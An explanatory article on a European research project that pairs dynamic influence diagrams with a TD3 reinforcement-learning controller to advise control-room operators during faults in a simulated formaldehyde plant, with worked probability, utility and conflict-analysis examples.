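# Deep reinforcement learning and influence diagrams as decision support for control room operators

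## The operator's task and the two kinds of model

A decision support system is software that recommends actions to a person, who makes the final decision. In the control room of a chemical plant, that person is an operator who watches the process on several screens and steps in when it leaves its normal range. The operator may have only minutes to respond to such a departure, called a process upset, before it becomes an accident or a shutdown. One group of European researchers has tried to help operators by using two kinds of artificial intelligence together. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model of the plant that diagnoses the fault and gives a range of safe settings. The second is a controller trained by trial and error, through deep reinforcement learning, to give an exact value.

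The group worked within Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC), an EU-funded doctoral training network coordinated by Technological University Dublin. CORDIS's *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical systems*, the EU's public record of the project, gives its aim as training 14 researchers to build AI that works with people rather than replacing them. The project began in January 2021 with a budget of about €3.6 million, according to ADAPT Centre's *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical systems*, and ended in January 2025, according to AIODP's *CISC*, a page on a European AI platform. The project's main test case is a simulated formaldehyde plant.

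### What an operator does in an upset

Automatic controllers run a modern plant most of the time, adjusting valves and motors to hold each temperature, pressure and flow near its set point, or target value. When a variable crosses a threshold, an alarm appears on the screen and the operator responds. *Analysing "Human-in-the-Loop" for Advances in Process Safety* (Amazu, Briwa and colleagues, 2023) divides the operator's work into monitoring, alarm handling, recovery planning and intervention.

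Suppose a low-pressure alarm sounds for a storage tank. The operator acknowledges it, checks the alarm list for others, and opens the tank's mimic, a diagram of one plant section with live readings and controls. The pressure and the flow of gas that should maintain it are both dropping. The operator finds the procedure for that alarm and works through its troubleshooting steps, then takes the gas valve out of automatic mode, enters a new flow and watches the pressure. If it keeps falling, either the diagnosis was wrong or the correction was too small, and the operator has to resume troubleshooting with less time left.

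No single step is difficult on its own. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty as having to combine many readings, allow for outside factors such as the weather, and predict the result of each possible action while further alarms arrive. Some of those are nuisance alarms, which have no bearing on the fault. Operators use the term "alarm flood" for alarms that come faster than anyone can read them.

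More data can therefore make a decision worse, even though free information never does harm in decision theory. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper from the 1990s that went online in 2013, explain why. A computer can display a reading with almost no effort, but a person needs time to read it, and in an emergency the value of acting falls with every delay. They cite psychology experiments in which people could hold five to nine items in mind at once, or only two when distracted. Those numbers come from the laboratory and hardly set a limit for a trained operator in front of a familiar screen, but the argument depends only on reading taking time.

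Written procedures should ease this burden on the operator, but they often add to it. In *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) cite a review of 770 major accidents in chemical plants in which operating procedures were the second most common contributing factor, at 17%, behind process failures at 19%. Operators depart from procedures that are inaccurate, incomplete or too complex. In their 2024 paper, Mietkiewicz and colleagues add procedures that are out of date or too long, and report that poor procedures contributed to the explosions at the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Longford gas plant.

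Automation also makes the operator's task harder. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out that long stretches of passive monitoring leave operators "out of the loop", yet these operators become critical the moment the automatic system fails. They then lack situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. Amazu and colleagues cite a figure that human error contributes to about 70% of process-industry accidents. This figure does not separate careless operators from competent ones whose screens and documents offered no usable answer. Decision support could change the outcome for the second group.

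### The simulated plant and its three scenarios

The CISC researchers needed a plant that they could break repeatedly. They adapted an existing simulator that produces 10,000 kg of 30% formaldehyde solution per hour by the partial oxidation of methanol with air:

CH₃OH + ½O₂ → CH₂O + H₂O

A second reaction oxidizes the formaldehyde further to carbon monoxide, which reduces the yield. Amazu and colleagues follow the material through the simulator's six sections (tank, methanol, compressor, heat recovery, reactor and absorber). A pump moves liquid methanol from the storage tank to a heater, where it turns to gas before mixing with compressed gas. A heat exchanger brings the mixture to about 200°C before it enters the reactor. Two more exchangers cool the reactor's output, the second to about 67°C, and a counterflow of water in the absorber takes up the formaldehyde. Because the sections depend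 on one another, fixing a problem in one can cause a problem in another. For example, adding water to the absorber lowers the temperature but can reduce the amount of product.

There are 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms, at three priority levels, and each has its own intervention procedure. The operator has three screens. One shows an overview of the plant, one shows whichever mimic is open, and one is a support panel with alarms, procedures and production graphs. For many of the controls, the operator switches a device from automatic to manual and then enters a value, such as a nitrogen flow, a pump power or a cooling temperature.

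In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, and the pressure drops unless nitrogen flows in to fill the space. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, identify the hazard as implosion of the tank. Air can also get in and form a flammable atmosphere. The operator has to put the nitrogen valve in manual mode, set the flow by hand, and keep a low-pressure switch from tripping during the seven minutes after the first alarm. The researchers also assumed that the low-flow alarm and the tank's safety valve were out of order, which removes an early warning and an automatic safeguard.

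The second scenario initially looks like the first, because the nitrogen flow is again too low. This time the primary nitrogen supply itself has failed, so adjusting its valve has no effect. The operator must switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile reduce the power of the methanol pump so that the pressure falls more slowly. The hard parts are telling this fault from the previous one and then managing the pressure until the backup supply starts.

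The third scenario begins when temperature control fails in the heat recovery section. The operator first tries adjusting the cooling water by hand, but this does not work because the researchers have placed the fault in equipment that only a field operator can repair on site. The supervisor sends someone out. To succeed, the control room operator must keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute by adjusting the temperature of its cooling water during an alarm flood. The published accounts differ slightly on where failure begins, which is at a very-high-temperature alarm in the 2023 design and at a pressure switch in the 2025 paper.

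### Probabilities, decisions and expected utility

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, linked by arrows that carry conditional probabilities, and is used to update beliefs from observations. A simple network might have three variables: whether a nitrogen valve has failed, whether the flow meter reads low, and whether the tank pressure is falling. One arrow runs from the valve to each of the two readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valve has failed in 1% of cases. The meter reads low in 90% of failures and 2% of normal cases, and the pressure falls in 80% of failures and 5% of normal cases. A low meter reading then raises the probability of a failed valve from 1% to about 31%. It rises no further because normal cases are so common that their false low readings outnumber the true ones. If the pressure is falling as well, the probability reaches about 88%.

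The same arithmetic works for larger graphs. A network represents the joint probability of all its variables as a product of local terms, one for each variable given its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it):

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

So the modeller fills in many modest tables, here mostly from the physical equations of the plant, in place of one impossibly large one.

A Bayesian network gives a diagnosis but no advice. An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes. It has four parts: a directed graph without cycles, a set of chance and decision variables, a probability distribution for each chance variable given its parents, and a set of utility functions that assign numbers to outcomes. The CISC group uses the "limited-memory" form, which does not assume that the decision maker remembers everything that came before or makes decisions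 in one strict order.

To compare actions, the diagram computes expected utility, the value of an action's possible outcomes averaged by their probabilities. The example in the 2023 paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues is the choice of a nitrogen flow when the outcome of interest is whether a low-pressure alarm goes off. With invented figures, where an alarm costs 100 and nitrogen has a small cost of its own, the calculation looks like this:

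| Nitrogen flow (m³/h) | Chance of alarm | Cost of nitrogen | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 70% | 2 | −72 |
| 4–5 | 10% | 5 | −15 |
| 6–7 | 9% | 7 | −16 |

The recommendation is 4–5, because the last bit of extra safety costs more than it is worth. In symbols, for an action *a*, outcomes *h* and observations *ε*:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) · P(h | a, ε)

The CISC papers print the last term as P(h | ε), without the action. Read literally, that term makes the chance of an alarm the same whatever flow the operator chooses. In their plant model the decision does change the probabilities, so the fuller form, which includes the action, fits it better.

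A dynamic influence diagram repeats the structure over time steps. The current pressure and the chosen flow determine the probabilities for the pressure a minute later, which are then used to calculate those for the following minute, and so on. The diagram can therefore predict alarms and compare actions by their likely results.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by practice. It acts on an environment, collects rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought more of them. For the nitrogen valve, the state is the agent's input, such as the tank pressure together with the latest readings and settings. The action is a new flow, which can be any number. The reward is higher the closer the process stays to its target; in the CISC work it is minus the total distance of the process variables from their set points.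 A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and training searches for a policy that collects the most reward over time.

"Over time" matters, since the setting that looks best this minute may be a poor one. The standard way to account for this is the Q-value, the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

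Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* the next state, *a′* the next action, and *γ* a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening the valve slightly gives a reward of −1 but lets the pressure keep falling, which leads to a state worth −10. Opening it wide overshoots a little and gives a reward of −2, but leads to a state worth −3. With *γ* at 0.9, the totals are −10 and −4.7, so opening the valve wide is better even though its immediate reward is lower.

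Pressures and flows vary continuously, so no table could list every state. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to estimate the Q-values and, in the version the CISC group chose, to output the action as well. Training took place on the simulator, where a bad guess does no harm.

### What each kind of advice lacks

The obvious alternative to both models is a set of rules, such as "if these alarms are active, follow that procedure". Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built such an aid for nuclear control rooms, using a database of abnormal symptoms. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the aid reduced both errors and decision time by 25% in a trial with 32 graduate students. They object, however, that rules take no account of uncertainty and need rewriting as the plant changes. In the nitrogen faults,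 for example, a low flow at first fits a failed controller and a failed supply equally well. A simple rule has to assume one of them, whereas a Bayesian network can keep both possibilities open until another reading separates them.

A defender of rules could reply that a good procedure also handles ambiguity, by telling the operator what to try first and what to do if that fails. The CISC system does much the same in the second scenario, where it first assumes that a control valve has failed and changes the diagnosis when the conflict in the readings persists. The case against rules is reasonable, but the CISC experiments did not test it directly, because none of the four groups used an automated rule-based adviser.

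Influence diagrams have their own weakness, which is that their advice is coarse. The CISC diagram divides each physical quantity into intervals, so it can only recommend an interval. In the first scenario it recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h, but the operator has to enter a single number. Finer intervals would make the advice more precise, but the probability tables grow so quickly that the model becomes too slow for live use. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found it infeasible, within their project, to model the whole process for the third scenario, so they built a smaller diagram for that situation alone.

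A learned policy can produce an exact number but cannot explain it. The number comes from a network of fitted weights, so an operator who doubts it has no named fault, probability or list of consequences to inspect. In a plant where a wrong setting can wreck a tank, this is a serious defect even if the policy is nearly always right, because the operator cannot tell when it is wrong. The CISC design therefore uses the influence diagram to find the fault and the range, and shows the learned controller's number only if it falls inside that range.

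### From the Space Shuttle to the CISC papers

The influence diagram is much older than the learned controller. Mietkiewicz and colleagues trace it to Ronald Howard and James Matheson's 1981 chapter *Influence Diagrams*. The Vista project, which Horvitz and Barry describe, applied the idea to live monitoring. It began in 1991 to help flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston watch the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems.

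The engineers' problem resembled the plant operator's, but they had less time and more at stake. If something went wrong during a critical engine burn, they had to decide whether to continue it, stop it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it down in the ocean. The second version of Vista went into service in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, the screen ranked the possible faults, including faulty sensors, by likelihood and the possible actions by expected utility. An action's utility fell the longer the engineer delayed it.

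Horvitz and Barry then applied the same reasoning to the display. They valued an extra item of data by computing the best action with and without it, then scoring both actions using all the data the computer has. If the action stays the same, showing the item has no value, and its value may be negative once the delay of reading it is included. Their only evidence that all this helped is the enthusiasm of experts and trainees. They report no trial that measured whether engineers decided faster or better.

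Weidl and colleagues used Bayesian networks for root cause analysis in industrial processes in 2005, also without testing the effect on operators. The other half of the CISC system came from Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, who had combined a probabilistic model with deep reinforcement learning for predictive maintenance, which involves deciding when a machine needs attention. Their specialized agent trains and acts only in the states that the probabilistic model selects.

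CISC combined these pieces and tested the result with people. At a safety conference in Southampton in September 2023, Amazu and colleagues presented the design of the experiment and Mietkiewicz and colleagues presented the combined system. The 2024 papers gave a full account of the models, reported the data from 92 participants, and proposed adding a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations, to predict when an operator is about to fail. The journal version of that extension, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in September. In 2025 Amazu and colleagues looked for early signs of failure in the control system's ordinary logs, and Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) examined physiological data from 41 participants.

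Nearly all of this work comes from one group of authors using one simulator. The 2024 paper discloses that two of them, Joseph Mietkiewicz and Anders Madsen, were employees of Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the influence diagrams.

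## Building the probabilistic model of the plant

An influence diagram needs a probability for every event it covers, including faults that nobody has seen in the plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues took most of these probabilities from the physical equations of the process and the rest from the logic of its controls. This approach suited a simulated plant because its equations are known and it has no accident history to learn from.

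### Variables and arrows

The diagram for the two nitrogen faults covers the methanol tank and leaves out the rest of the plant. Its nodes, or variables, are of six kinds:

| Kind of node | Examples in the tank diagram |
|---|---|
| Decision | automatic control on or off; set point for nitrogen flow or pump power; primary or backup nitrogen supply |
| Physical value | nitrogen flow, pump power, mass and volume of gas, pressure |
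| Past value | the pressure one minute earlier |
| Fault | failed control valve, failed primary supply |
| Consequence | tank explosion, tank implosion |
| Utility | the cost of each consequence |

The arrows run from causes to effects. When automatic control is on, the set point takes a fixed value. The set point and any fault determine the nitrogen flow, which adds gas to the tank. The pump removes liquid, which leaves the gas more room. The mass and volume of the gas determine the pressure. The pressure determines the chance of an accident, and each accident has a cost.

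For the temperature fault, the group built two smaller modules with the same methods. One manages the flow of cooling water in the absorber, and the other recommends a temperature for the reactor's cooling water.

### The pressure equation

The link between gas and pressure is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure and volume to the amount of gas and its temperature. In the diagram's units it becomes:

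P = M × 8314 × 298 / (28 × V)

Here *P* is the pressure in pascals, *M* the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and *V* the volume of gas in cubic metres. The other numbers are the gas constant (8,314 joules per kilomole per kelvin), the temperature (298 K, or 25°C) and the molar mass of nitrogen (28 kg per kilomole).

Suppose the tank holds 100 m³ of gas, a volume chosen for easy arithmetic. With 114.5 kg of nitrogen, the pressure is about 101,300 Pa, within the diagram's safe band of 101,200 to 102,600 Pa. With 109.4 kg, it is about 96,800 Pa, the threshold below which the diagram treats an accident as certain. Losing about 5 kg of nitrogen, less than 5% of the gas, would therefore take the tank from normal operation to the accident threshold.

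The 2024 paper mislabels two of the constants. It gives the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius and describes 28 as the molar mass of methanol, which is 32. The numbers in the printed formula are correct for nitrogen at 25°C, so the errors appear to be only in the description. If they had reached the calculation, a temperature of 298°C would have nearly doubled the pressure, and a molar mass of 32 would have put the normal tank at about 88,700 Pa, far below the danger threshold. In the published reviews of the paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, one reviewer asked for the equations to be explained in detail, but no reviewer mentioned the labels.

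The formula treats the gas as pure nitrogen at a constant temperature, although some methanol evaporates into the same space.

The equation also gives the time an operator has before the pressure falls to 96,800 Pa if the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running. Automatic control normally holds the nitrogen flow at about 3.9 to 4 m³/h, which roughly matches the plant's output. Producing 10,000 kg of 30% formaldehyde solution an hour takes at least 3,200 kg of methanol, or about 4 m³ of liquid, and nitrogen has to fill the space this liquid leaves. Without nitrogen, 100 m³ of gas reaches 96,800 Pa when it has expanded to about 104.7 m³, which takes 70 minutes at 4 m³/h. In a fuller tank with only 10 m³ of gas, it takes seven minutes. Halving the pump's flow doubles both times, which is why the diagram includes pump power as a decision.

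### From equations to probability tables

The equation gives a single pressure for each pair of gas mass and volume values, but the diagram divides these variables into intervals. Pressure therefore needs a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of a variable's states for every combination of its parents' states. To fill in this table, Mietkiewicz and colleagues generated 25 values within each interval of gas mass and each interval of gas volume. They applied the equation to these values and calculated how often the result fell in each pressure interval.

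For example, one entry of such a table could cover masses between 114 and 115 kg and volumes between 99 and 101 m³ (intervals invented for illustration). Combining 25 evenly spaced masses with 25 evenly spaced volumes from these intervals gives 625 pressures. About 55% of them fall in the safe band, 44% below it and 1% above it.

The midpoints of those two intervals, 114.5 kg and 100 m³, are the values for the normal tank from the earlier example, whose pressure is inside the safe band. Yet the table gives a 44% chance that the pressure is below the band, entirely because we don't know where in each interval the true value lies. Narrowing the intervals to 0.5 kg and 0.5 m³ around the same midpoint raises the share of safe results from 55% to about 71%.

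Some of this blurring is harmless because real instruments also have errors. Mietkiewicz and colleagues argue that the width of the intervals should reflect the uncertainty of the physical measurements, but leave the best choice of widths to future work.

Some of the model's probability tables cannot be calculated from physics. For instance, the nitrogen flow under automatic control with a failed valve depends on the design of the control system, so the researchers set that table by logic. When automatic control is on, the flow is almost certain to be in its normal range if there is no fault, but most of the probability moves to the low flows if there is one. The prior probability of each fault, meaning its probability before any readings arrive, also cannot be calculated from the gas law.

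### Why the intervals cannot be very fine

Narrow intervals make tables large because each parent multiplies the number of entries by its number of states. A variable with ten states and four direct parents, each also with ten states, needs a table with 10⁵ = 100,000 entries.

The remedy is to put intermediate variables between the parents and the child. If two of the parents lead to one intermediate variable and the other two lead to another, each intermediate variable needs 1,000 entries. The child then has only the two intermediate variables as parents and also needs 1,000 entries, for a total of 3,000. With 20 states per variable, the total would be 24,000 entries, compared with 3.2 million without the intermediate variables.

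In the tank diagram, the mass and volume of the gas are intermediate variables between the pressure and the variables that affect it, so the pressure needs only two parents instead of a direct arrow from each of those variables. They also make the model easier to read, because each table corresponds to one recognizable equation. However, the value of each intermediate variable is rounded to an interval again, which adds to the blurring.

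### Putting a cost on each outcome

To turn predictions into advice, the diagram needs a measure of how bad each outcome is. Mietkiewicz and colleagues assign each consequence a monetary cost. For a tank explosion, they suggest about USD 1 million, a figure from a standard handbook on accidents in the process industries.

The tank can explode from too much pressure or implode from too little. The paper at one point describes an explosion as inevitable below 96,800 Pa, but this must be the threshold for implosion.

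Suppose that an implosion also costs $1 million and that the diagram compares two nitrogen flows. The probabilities below are invented:

| Nitrogen flow (m³/h) | Chance of implosion | Chance of explosion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 0.6% | 0.1% | −$7,000 |
| 6–7 | 0.1% | 0.4% | −$5,000 |

For the lower flow, the calculation is −(0.006 + 0.001) × $1,000,000 = −$7,000. The diagram recommends the higher flow because its expected loss is smaller.

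The recommendation depends on the ratio of the two costs, which are equal here. If an implosion cost less than $600,000 and an explosion still cost $1 million, the lower flow would be better. Doubling both costs would not change the recommendation, because both totals would double.

The absolute size of the cost assigned to an accident matters when the action to prevent it is expensive. Suppose slowing the methanol pump loses $3,000 of production and lowers the chance of an implosion by 0.4 percentage points. If the accident costs $1 million, slowing the pump avoids an expected loss of $4,000 and is worth doing. If the accident costs $500,000, it avoids only $2,000, which is less than the lost production. A cost estimate that included the tank but omitted injuries could therefore lead the diagram to recommend against slowing the pump when slowing it would be worthwhile.

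### Predicting ten minutes ahead

Mietkiewicz and colleagues make the diagram dynamic by chaining ten copies of it, one for each of the next ten minutes. Each copy updates the mass of gas from the previous pressure, then combines mass and volume to predict the next pressure. The system can therefore warn the operator of a critical event up to ten minutes before it happens.

The loss of precision from using intervals accumulates along this chain, because the diagram passes only the probability of each interval from one minute to the next, not the pressure's position within it. A pressure just above the danger threshold therefore gets the same forecast as one near the top of the same interval. This makes the forecasts for later minutes less certain than the equations alone would make them. Finer intervals would reduce the added uncertainty but enlarge the tables in all ten copies.

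The forecast also assumes that the operator responds correctly every minute. In each copy, an arrow runs from the past pressure to the decision, so the diagram can choose the best action for the predicted pressure at that time. An operator who spends three minutes reading a procedure will face a lower pressure than the forecast showed. New readings correct for this when the system runs the diagram again, but the first warning may still be too optimistic.

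### Detecting a fault from conflicting readings

The system has to detect that something is wrong before it can recommend anything. A low probability under the model is not enough to show this, because when there are many readings, every particular combination of them is improbable. With 20 independent readings that each have three equally likely values, any one combination has a probability of less than one in three billion, even when the plant is running normally.

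The CISC system uses a different test, called conflict analysis, which Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues introduced in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (1990). It compares the probability of seeing the readings together with the probability they would have if they were unrelated:

conf(e) = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

As Laskey explains in *Conflict and Surprise* (1991), the conflict measure compares the model with a simpler one in which the observations are independent. In a healthy plant, readings are usually consistent with one another, since a normal valve setting goes with a normal flow. The joint probability in the denominator is then larger than the product of the individual probabilities in the numerator, and the measure is negative. A positive value means that the readings are less likely to occur together under the model than if they were independent, and the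 system flags a conflict.

Suppose that automatic control is on 90% of the time and that the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, mostly in manual mode. Unrelated, the two would occur together 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the time. Suppose the model says they occur together only 1% of the time. With natural logarithms (and invented probabilities, as before), the measure is:

conf = log(0.045 / 0.01) ≈ 1.5

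The value is positive, so automatic control and a low flow are in conflict. The system then looks for a fault that would explain them. Suppose that a failed control valve has a prior probability of 1%, and that the probability of all three together (automatic control on, low flow and failed valve) is 0.85%. Including the fault changes the measure to:

conf = log(0.045 × 0.01 / 0.0085) ≈ −2.9

The conflict has disappeared, and the system reports the failed valve as the fault. The probability of that fault has risen from 1% to 0.0085 / 0.01 = 85%. Jensen and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which would turn the two values into 2.2 and −4.2 without changing their signs.

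Their paper also gives the general rule that a hypothesis explains a conflict away if the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its prior probability is larger than the conflict. In the example, the fault becomes 85 times more probable, and the logarithm of 85 is about 4.4, well above the conflict of 1.5.

In the second scenario, the system revises its first diagnosis when it re-evaluates the plant ten seconds later and finds that the flow still does not match the set point. It then recommends the backup supply.

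### What experience with conflict analysis shows

Jensen and colleagues first tried the measure on MUNIN, a medical system for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They asked the model's builder for a complete set of normal findings, entered them and got a conflict of 23.3. They traced it through the network to a single measurement, which the builder had given as 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5. Such errors stand out because a flawed observation tends to be negatively correlated with the sound ones (Kjærulff, 2005, *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*).

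However, findings can also conflict when the readings are correct but the case is rare. In another of their examples, a burglar alarm goes off although a seismometer in the house registers no vibration. The conflict measure, a base-2 logarithm, is 4.5, so the two findings occur together about 23 times less often than if they were unrelated. The owner sees heavy rain outside and realizes that a flood has set off the alarm. In *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (1995), Kim and Valtorta describe the difficulty of telling a rare case that the model covers from one that lies outside it. In a plant, the operator can rely on the diagram's predictions, and therefore use its advice, only if the model covers the case.

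The test closest to a control room used data from a real coal-fired power plant. Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, had planned to model the plant's faults, but the engineers could not list them or say how they would appear in the readings. Faults were also too rare to learn from data. The researchers instead trained a Bayesian network on normal operation only, using 9,600 snapshots of 87 signals, with each signal's values divided into just three intervals.

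They then ran the network on a period when a pipe feeding coal into the plant clogged. The conflict turned positive at observation 1136 and stayed so. The plant's staff, who discussed the results only after the analysis, placed the start of the blockage between observations 1100 and 1144. The network could not identify the fault, because it did not model faults and the pipe had no sensor. It instead flagged the reading for the coal's water content, which the engineers considered a reasonable explanation of the imbalance.

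This result supports using conflict analysis as an alarm. It gives less support to the CISC group's further step of identifying the fault, which works only if the diagram already includes that fault.

Nielsen and Jensen also found that a negative value does not rule out a fault. On simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors, the measure stayed negative even during large leaks and severe losses of efficiency. This happens because the measure adds the conflict within each group of readings to the conflict between groups. If the readings within two groups agree strongly, giving values of −3 and −2, a conflict of +4 between the groups still leaves a total of −1. The larger faults showed up only as jumps in the measure, and Nielsen and Jensen had no method yet for detecting jumps automatically. Changes in the power plant's load also made the measure jump, so a simple rule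 about jumps would have raised false alarms.

The CISC fault detector is less prone to this problem because it compares only a few variables, such as the control mode, the set point and the flow. With so few variables, a rule that flags anything above zero is reasonable, but it would become less reliable if the calculation also included dozens of correlated sensors.

### How errors in the model would show

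Errors are easiest to find in the tables derived from physical equations. If a constant or an interval is wrong, the predicted pressure will drift from the measured pressure, and anyone can compare the two a minute later. The group has published its models and code but not the simulator, so outsiders can inspect the tables but cannot run this comparison on the simulated plant.

Tables that come from logic or judgement are harder to check. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say these tables need careful revision and suggest using plant data to improve them. A wrong prior for a fault, for example, may not show in the diagnosis. If the valve in the earlier example failed in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, and everything else about the valve and the flow stayed the same, the probability that it had failed would be only about 36% after the readings. The fault would still resolve the conflict, because the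 test measures how much more probable a fault has become, not how probable it is after the readings. The system would therefore name the valve at either failure rate, but at the lower rate it would more likely be wrong than right. Showing the operator the probability next to the name would reveal the difference.

A wrong cost produces no conflict, because costs are not used to compare the readings. It can change the recommended action without any sign of an error. The way to find such an error is to vary the costs and see where the recommendation changes, as it did at $600,000 in the example of the two nitrogen flows.

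If no listed fault resolves the conflict, that is at least evidence that something unknown is happening. A fault missing from the model is more dangerous when it looks like a listed one. Suppose the flow meter sticks at a low value while the actual flow is normal. The evidence is the same as before, automatic control with a low reading, so the diagram may attribute the reading to the control valve and recommend more nitrogen for a tank that already has enough. The steady pressure should contradict this diagnosis, but only if the comparison includes pressure and gives it enough weight.

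One remedy is to add a state for "some other fault". *Adaptive Root Cause Analysis Under Uncertainties in Industrial Process Operation* (Weidl, Vollmar and Dahlquist, 2003) allows for such a state in its diagnostic networks for a steel rolling mill. Jensen and colleagues had already objected that nobody knows which probabilities to give it, because its effects depend on what the unknown fault is. The builders of MUNIN had to feed their network conflicting data and adjust the probability tables until the "other" state responded. That may be acceptable for raising an alarm, but an influence diagram has no basis for recommending a set point when the fault is unknown.

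### Comparison with earlier industrial networks

*Applications of object-oriented Bayesian networks* (Weidl, Madsen and Israelson, 2005) describes a direct predecessor of the CISC diagram, a prototype for pulp digesting and screening. Anders Madsen co-authored the work on both systems. The prototype had a similar aim, to help an operator find the cause of an abnormality and correct it before production stopped, but it divided the work differently.

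Weidl and colleagues' system ranked possible root causes by probability and then ranked corrective actions by probability and cost. It used an influence diagram only in the last step, to decide how urgent it was to take one action over another for the same cause. In the CISC system, one influence diagram both predicts the state of the tank and chooses the action. Weidl and colleagues also ran a separate physical model of pressures and flows to estimate quantities that no sensor measured, and passed the results to the Bayesian networks as evidence. The CISC group instead built its equations into the probability tables, so the diagram can predict the effect of a new nitrogen flow, though this requires the rounding described above.

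The rolling mill networks were coarser still, classifying each signal as low, normal or high and its trend as decreasing, steady or increasing. Weidl, Vollmar and Dahlquist generated the networks automatically from an existing library of failure trees, charts linking each failure to its possible causes and symptoms. When a steel plate was not cut through, for example, the network gave a damaged nozzle as the most probable cause, at 62.9%. Three levels per signal are enough to suggest which part to inspect, but they would be of little use for choosing between nitrogen flows of 4 and 7 m³/h.

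Both earlier systems used object-oriented networks, in which a model of one component becomes a reusable block inside a larger model. A plant with twenty similar valves then needs one valve model instead of twenty. Reusing blocks reduces the work of building a large network, but each block still needs good probabilities. The CISC group did not have to build a large network because it modelled only a tank and parts of the cooling.

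Industrial practice also offers a way to check a diagram before anyone relies on it. *A methodology for developing local smart diagnostic models using expert knowledge*, by Madsen, Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues, divides the development of a diagnostic network into six steps, which developers repeat until the model is satisfactory: begin, design, implement, test, analyse and deploy. The 2024 CISC paper describes the design and implementation in detail, then reports an experiment with people using the complete system. It does not separately report how often the diagram found the right fault or how closely its predicted pressures matched the simulated ones. If a participant made a poor decision, the experiment alone could not show whether the diagram had given bad advice or the person had misused good advice.

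Finally, the earlier systems could learn from their users. When an operator confirmed the actual cause of a problem, Weidl, Vollmar and Dahlquist used that answer to update the probability tables, so the network followed changes in the plant as equipment aged or maintenance crews replaced parts. The CISC diagram's tables stay fixed after it is built. That does no harm in a simulator whose equations never change, but in a working plant the tables would gradually become wrong.

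## Training the learned controller

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that in the first scenario, the learned controller suggested a nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h, which is within the 4 to 7 m³/h range that the influence diagram recommends. To train such a controller, the designer must define the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and then choose a training algorithm.

### State, action and reward

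The agent needs to know which way the plant is heading. A tank at 101,000 Pa needs more nitrogen if its pressure is falling than if it is recovering, and one reading cannot distinguish the two. Mietkiewicz and colleagues therefore build the state from the current readings *y*, the readings one step earlier, and the setting *a* that came before each:

sₜ = ⟨(yₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂), (yₜ, aₜ₋₁)⟩

If the pressure drops from 101,200 to 101,000 Pa while the nitrogen flow stays at 2 m³/h, the state is ⟨(101,200, 2), (101,000, 2)⟩. It contains both the rate of the fall and the flow that did not stop it.

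The action is a single continuous value for nitrogen flow, pump power or cooling water temperature. The policy is deterministic, so the same state always gives the same value. This suits operators, who would have little use for advice that changed when the plant's state had not.

In symbols, with sp for set point, the reward for staying near the targets is:

r = −Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ,sp|

This formula adds pascals to degrees, so the weight of each error depends on its units. If the pressure is 500 Pa off and the reactor temperature is 5 degrees off, the reward is −505, and the pressure error contributes a hundred times as much as the temperature error. The agent would gain more by removing 6 Pa of pressure error than by correcting the temperature completely.

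The usual solution is to divide each error by a deviation that the designer considers tolerable. With tolerances of 1,000 Pa and 5 degrees, the two errors become 0.5 and 1, so the temperature error now counts for more. Choosing the tolerances is a judgement about priorities, much like choosing the costs in the influence diagram. The formula in the CISC papers shows no scaling, although the program may scale the readings before using them.

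### The TD3 algorithm

The CISC group trained its agents with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger designed for continuous actions (*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, 2018). The policy network is called the actor, and the network that estimates Q-values is called the critic. Training adjusts the actor to favour actions with higher estimated Q-values.

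The weakness of this arrangement is that the critic's errors pass to the policy, as *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on robust control of dynamical systems, explains. The errors that pass also tend to be overestimates. Suppose two settings both have a true value of −10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The errors average zero, but the higher of the two estimates is −8 three times out of four and −12 otherwise, so it averages −9. An actor that looks for high estimates will therefore find settings that the critic overrates. Each estimate also helps train the estimates for earlier states, so the error spreads.

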